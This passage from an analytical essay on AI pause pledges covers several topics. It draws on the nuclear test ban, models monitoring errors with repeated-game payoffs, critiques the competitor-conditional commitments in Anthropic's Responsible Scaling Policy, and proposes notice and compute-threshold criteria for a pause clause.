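The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 had no such list. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing late that year without a treaty. American scientists then secretly ran a few dozen experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, to make sure that weapons wouldn't go off by accident. The government decided that the experiments didn't count as tests. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a large series of explosions that it had prepared in secret, and within two months it set off the biggest bomb in history. The United States didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. When it joined a partial test ban in 1963, its military insisted on staying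 ready to resume, so the Americans also came to treat preparation as an ordinary precaution.

The comparison with AI holds in several respects. A ban on the most visible activity left others running, the permitted work favoured the countries with the best laboratories, and safety was a common reason for continuing. But it fails in four others:

- Physics supplies a fairly clear line between a subcritical experiment and an explosion. No natural line separates a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP from one of 11 × 10²³.
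- Explosions shake the ground and can release radioactive gas, and a worldwide network of stations listens for them. A large training run looks much like any other use of a data centre.
- Simulation mostly helps to maintain old weapons, because armed forces are reluctant to rely on a radically new design that nobody has exploded. A developer can test a model improved by RL as thoroughly as any other and sell it the next day.
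- A slightly better bomb changes little for a country that can already destroy its rival. A slightly better AI model may help to build the next one.

Because of the last two differences, the test ban is a poor argument for tolerating all gray-zone work on AI, but a better one for listing at the start which activities each side will continue. The American list of 1997 didn't satisfy India, but countries that signed later could not easily claim surprise.

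### A repeated game with mistakes

Even a clear list doesn't give either side a reason to keep to it. Game theorists study this problem with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times. In each round, sides A and B each decide whether to refrain from some gray-zone work or pursue it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B pursues |
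|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pursues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If they play once, each side does better by pursuing the work, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if the other pursues the work too. Both therefore pursue it and get 2, although each would get 3 if both abstained.

In a repeated game, each side can threaten the other's future payoffs. Suppose both refrain until one pursues the work, and then both pursue it for good. Let w be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3w now. Refraining forever is worth 3 / (1 − w). Breaking the pledge is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2w / (1 − w). Refraining is at least as good when

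3 ≥ 4(1 − w) + 2w, or w ≥ ½

So the threat sustains restraint if each side cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. A round is the time it takes a side to learn what the other did and respond. An activity that takes two years to discover makes rounds long, and governments usually give less weight to what happens in two years than in two months. A side that expects a decisive breakthrough soon also gives the next round less weight. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes this point about Amodei. The commenter expects him not to fake a pause unless superintelligence is only months away, because until then he would lose trust for very minor gains.

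The threat to end a pause after any breach works badly when the sides mistake permitted activity for a breach. Suppose each side independently makes this mistake in 10% of rounds, and any alarm ends the pause. The chance that neither side makes it in a given round is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pause has a 19% chance of ending each round and lasts 1/0.19, or about 5.3, rounds on average. If a round takes three months, two honest rivals would abandon their pause after about sixteen months on average.

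Mistakes also make cheating more attractive, because a side has less to lose if the pause will probably collapse anyway. Let q be the chance that the pledge survives a round in which neither side cheats, and s the chance that it survives a round in which one side does. The required weight becomes w ≥ 1 / (2q − s).

| Share of breaches the other side sees | Weight needed with no false alarms | Weight needed with 10% false alarms on each side |
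|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.77 | No weight is enough |

In the bottom row, cheating adds so little risk of ending the pause that even a perfectly patient side would cheat. Small experiments and research by AI agents probably belong in that row or below it, because a rival can hardly observe them. Including them in the pledge would add false alarms but deter very little cheating.

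Economists call this problem imperfect monitoring. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cartels whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when someone cheats and when demand is weak. Such a cartel can survive if a low price sets off a temporary price war, after which everyone cooperates again. The price wars happen even when nobody has cheated, but without them cheating would be profitable.

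The same approach improves the pause. Assume that each side has a weight of 0.9, sees every real breach, and raises a false alarm in 10% of rounds. Ending cooperation for good after the first alarm gives each side an average of about 2.4 per round, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. Suspending the pause for two rounds and then resuming gives about 2.75, and two rounds is the shortest suspension that deters cheating. A real government might find it hard to resume a pause it had just denounced, so the pledge would need to set the length of a suspension in advance.

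In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why rivals misread each other. He asked whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. A neighbour can ignore a fortress because it protects its owner without threatening anyone. If defensive and offensive weapons look the same, each state has to prepare for the worst, and its preparations frighten the other. Safety repairs to an AI model have this problem, because from outside, a training run that fixes a fault looks just like one that adds a capability.

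The harm from misjudging an alarm depends on Jervis's question of whether offense or defense has the advantage. If a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, a government can't safely wait to investigate an alarm. It can wait for better evidence if it could protect itself even after falling behind. Nobody knows which is true of AI, and each government's guess will affect its response to an alarm at least as much as the evidence does.

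### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic has already written a pledge that depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has included three commitments about competitors since its February version:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
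| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own reduction of risk matches or exceeds theirs |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

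A competitor can get some idea of what it would have to do from the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what a strong argument should cover. For models that could automate research, a developer should show, for example, that hackers working for leading states are unlikely to steal the weights, that its own employees can't misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

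But the competitor couldn't tell whether it had done enough, because the policy doesn't say which competitors count or who judges their arguments. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, and acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

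None of the three commitments distinguishes gray-zone activities from others. A competitor that stopped pretraining but continued RL wouldn't know whether Anthropic considered this restraint. It wouldn't know whether stopping everything would be enough either, because Anthropic commits to matching arguments about risk, not to matching a pause. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads ends as soon as Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. A rival could cause this without breaking any promise, by distilling Anthropic's models or improving its own training methods.

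The condition about every competitor is also easy to escape, because one careless developer is enough. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary on the November delay, makes a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The commitment about a lead avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on other developers behaving well.

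GovAI points out that earlier versions of the policy were conditional too, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them if others do or if it has a clear lead. In the repeated game, the old policy resembles refraining until the rival pursues the work, and the new one resembles pursuing it until the rival refrains. If both sides follow the new rule, neither refrains first and both stay at a payoff of 2.

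In announcing the February version, Anthropic (2026) defended the change by arguing that some of the protections needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. GovAI concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place promises that Anthropic wouldn't honour. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever others do.

Amodei attributes the company's delay in November to a higher standard that it set for itself, which was separate from these conditions. In an April update to the policy, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It is still unclear whether Anthropic would join a complete pause by everyone, since Amodei's objection about authoritarian states wouldn't apply if they paused too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say directly whether he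 would support a pause that covered all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not.

Anthropic didn't write its policy as an offer to a foreign government, so expecting it to be as precise as a treaty is unfair. But a government that announced a pause "as long as others do the same" would leave its rival with the same questions and would have to answer them during a dispute.

### Criteria to state in advance

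A pledge can reduce these disputes by including tests that both sides can apply before they act. Four seem most useful.

**Size of the gain.** An earlier version of Anthropic's policy is a useful model because it counted gains from gray-zone work. From October 2024, it required a new full assessment after effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Two governments could agree to ignore gains below a fourfold increase in effective compute since the pause began, and to hold talks above it. If methods improve threefold a year, gains would reach that threshold in about fifteen months. At sixteenfold a year, the median rate for catching up with existing models, they would reach it in six months.

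Any such number has to be measured, and the result may be ambiguous. Anthropic found its own capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but it was unclear whether they had passed it. Exceeding the allowance should therefore start a discussion rather than automatically end the pause.

**Visibility.** A side should be able to end the pause only over conduct that it can observe. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original date for pretraining and none will see the new one. But it also notes that the company's stock-market prospectus had described a delay, and believes Anthropic did postpone something because a false statement there carries legal risk. Governments could likewise require companies to report their large runs under penalty of law, though a rival would trust the reports only as far as it trusted the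 other country's courts. Hiding something that a side had promised to report should count as defection even if the gain was small, since the other side would have no reason to believe its later reports.

A pledge could leave reversible work free within the allowance and restrict irreversible steps much more tightly. A developer can cut back inference time at any point and lock away the weights from an RL run, but nobody can recall a published training method or a model that people have downloaded. Anthropic now does something similar with research, assessing whether significant algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Two governments could ask their developers to hold new methods at that stage until the pause ended. This would limit growth during the pause but not the jump afterwards,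 because each side would still accumulate methods for later.

A rival is less likely to mistake a safety repair for an upgrade if the developer announces the repair beforehand, with the size and purpose of the run. A notice doesn't prove that the purpose is genuine, but a run without one becomes much stronger evidence of bad faith. War on the Rocks argues that such voluntary measures, which rivals used during the Cold War to avoid accidents, can also give early warning when one side departs from what the other has come to expect. They are easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Unlike notice of a troop movement, notice of a repair reveals a fault in a model people are using, so it would have to be vague about the fault and precise about the computation.

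Together, the four criteria could produce a clause like this:

> Each side will give the other 14 days' notice before any post-training run above 10²² FLOP on its best model, and before anyone releases that model's weights. If effective compute has grown more than fourfold since the pause began, the two sides will meet. If a side fails to give notice, the other may suspend its own restraint for six months, after which the pause resumes.

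Under this clause, a large RL run without notice counts as defection. Both sides can still make repairs with notice, build data centres and give customers longer reasoning. In the repeated game, a six-month suspension lasts two rounds if each round takes three months, which is enough to deter a breach that the other side is sure to see.

The clause does little to limit small experiments and research by AI agents. Their results count towards the fourfold allowance, but a rival would see them only in a released model or a declared training run, perhaps years later. A government that can't accept this should object before the pause begins, because afterwards it would be complaining about something both sides had knowingly left open.
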